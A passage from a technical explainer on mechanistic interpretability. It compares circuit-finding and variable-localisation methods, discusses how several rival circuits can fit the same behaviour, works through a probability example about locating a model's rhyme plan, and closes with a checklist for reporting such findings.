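Passing any of the three strict tests means only that the test did not detect a discrepancy, which is more likely when the data are few or noisy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real discrepancies. They also conclude that the damage caused by knocking out a circuit is not enough to establish its quality, because for names and dates, replacing activations throughout the whole model did less damage than replacing those in the circuit alone.

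### Rival circuits and rival algorithms

Several circuits can remain plausible even when their scores are measured precisely. On the names task, Asiaee found that restoring a circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4 per cent of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour, while restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent. More samples would narrow the intervals around these figures but would not show which circuit better describes the mechanism. Asiaee says the method addresses how to estimate a score, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

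The settings of the search can matter even more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for circuits on the same task and model with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. These statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement pointed to early layers, and the next most common to late ones.

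Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A ten-connection circuit that lies entirely inside one with 1,000 connections has an overlap of only 1 per cent. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they included, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits. That is less worrying, but still a lot of disagreement for an editor who needs to know where to intervene. The study covers one small model and one task.

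Circuits with different structures can perform the same computation, as they did in work by Bayat Makou and colleagues that Mahale cites. This doesn't seem to explain Mahale's own result, because the circuits there agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Several explanations can satisfy the same fixed criteria perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They then used interchange interventions to look for two candidate algorithms in the network.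 Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, and they fitted the network in a total of 159 ways.

The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows why rival circuits matter for editing. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then outputs 1 if only the "at least one" condition is true. Another computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then outputs 1 if either is true. An editor who believed the network used the first algorithm would look for a "both" variable to change, but there is no such variable if the network uses the second.

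When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts are not estimates for language models. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, and the same algorithm in two sets of neurons counts as two rivals. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might not have this problem, but think that anyone who believes so should show why.

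They also note that an explanation need not be unique to be useful for prediction or control. That seems right for a narrow edit. If two circuits predict the same result for replacing "night" with "light", including its side effects, an editor can proceed without choosing between them. If their predictions differ, the editor should first run an experiment that distinguishes them.

### How the methods compare

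Mueller and colleagues' benchmark scores each circuit-finding method by the gap between the behaviour of the circuits it finds and that of the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
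| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution patching with gradients from several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Edge attribution patching only estimates the effects that direct patching measures, yet it did much better on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because direct patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

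The benchmark also compares methods for finding a variable inside a hidden vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the high-level model to learn its directions. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS averaged 77 per cent accuracy across Gemma-2's layers, compared with 63 per cent for selected neurons and 51 per cent for selected sparse-autoencoder features. When the variable was the carried "one" in addition, every method, including DAS, performed at chance in Gemma-2.

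Reporting only the best layer can reverse the ranking of two methods. For the answer itself in Qwen-2.5, swapping the whole vector had an average accuracy of 35 per cent across layers, and DAS had 86 per cent. In each method's best layer, swapping the whole vector reached 99 per cent and DAS reached 95 per cent. Both the average and the best-layer result are useful, but an editor comparing methods needs to know which one a paper reports.

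*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. In the competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped find better circuits. Non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables, but their results need to be checked against an untrained network. None of the benchmark's tasks was designed to test planning, so the rankings are mainly useful for choosing which method to try first.

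### Two tests with the same weakness

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the same mistake could affect them all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an editor gives a site at the line break a 20 per cent chance of holding a plan for a word, a 20 per cent chance of holding only the sound to rhyme with, and a 60 per cent chance of holding neither. Patching the site has a 90 per cent chance of changing the rhyme if the site holds the plan or the sound, and a 10 per cent chance if it holds neither.

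After one success, the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the plan, 0.18 for the sound and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for neither, so the probability of the plan is 0.18 / 0.42, or 43 per cent. The editor could then run DAS on similar prompt pairs, with the same chances of success as before. Alternatively, the editor could try a swap that keeps the rhyme but changes the planned word. Suppose this swap succeeds with probability 0.6 if the site holds the plan and 0.05 otherwise.

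| What the site holds | Before testing | After a successful patch | Then a successful DAS test | Or a successful same-rhyme swap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan for the word | 20% | 43% | 49% | 90% |
| Only the sound | 20% | 43% | 49% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 60% | 14% | 2% | 2.5% |

The patch and DAS together nearly rule out an irrelevant site, but they can't distinguish a plan from a sound. An editor who overlooked this might treat the tests as independent, with each success three times as likely with a plan (0.9) as without one (0.3 on average). The odds of a plan would then rise from 1:4 to 9:4, giving a probability of 69 per cent instead of 49.

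The same-rhyme swap is more informative because it rarely succeeds without a plan, even though it often fails when there is one. Methods can also share other weaknesses, such as relying on the same few prompts, a site chosen from the same noisy search, or features from the same transcoder.

### What a report on a located plan should contain

1. The claim, written before the search: what the plan represents, where it should be, which later and intermediate steps it should affect, and what result would count against it.
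2. The base and source prompts, everything that differs between them, and the other explanations that predict the same result.
3. Every layer, position, component, direction and measure that the researchers tried, including those that failed.
4. The division of prompts between finding the site, tuning the method and the final test, with a description of what is new in the final set.
5. The chosen site's score on the final set, the number of independent prompts, the result for each prompt, and an interval that treats prompts rather than samples as the unit.
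6. Results of the same procedure at random sites and with random vectors, and on a network with random weights if the method learns its own directions.
7. Results on swaps for which the rival explanations make different predictions.
8. The sensitivity of the location to other reasonable settings, and any other circuit that scores about as well.
9. Evidence that the model uses the site in normal runs, and whether it can get the same information from elsewhere.
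10. The result of the edit itself: its strength, its success at the chosen site and at others, its effect on intermediate steps, and any damage on unrelated prompts.
11. The models, tasks and kinds of prompt that the evidence covers, with the code and data needed to repeat the tests.
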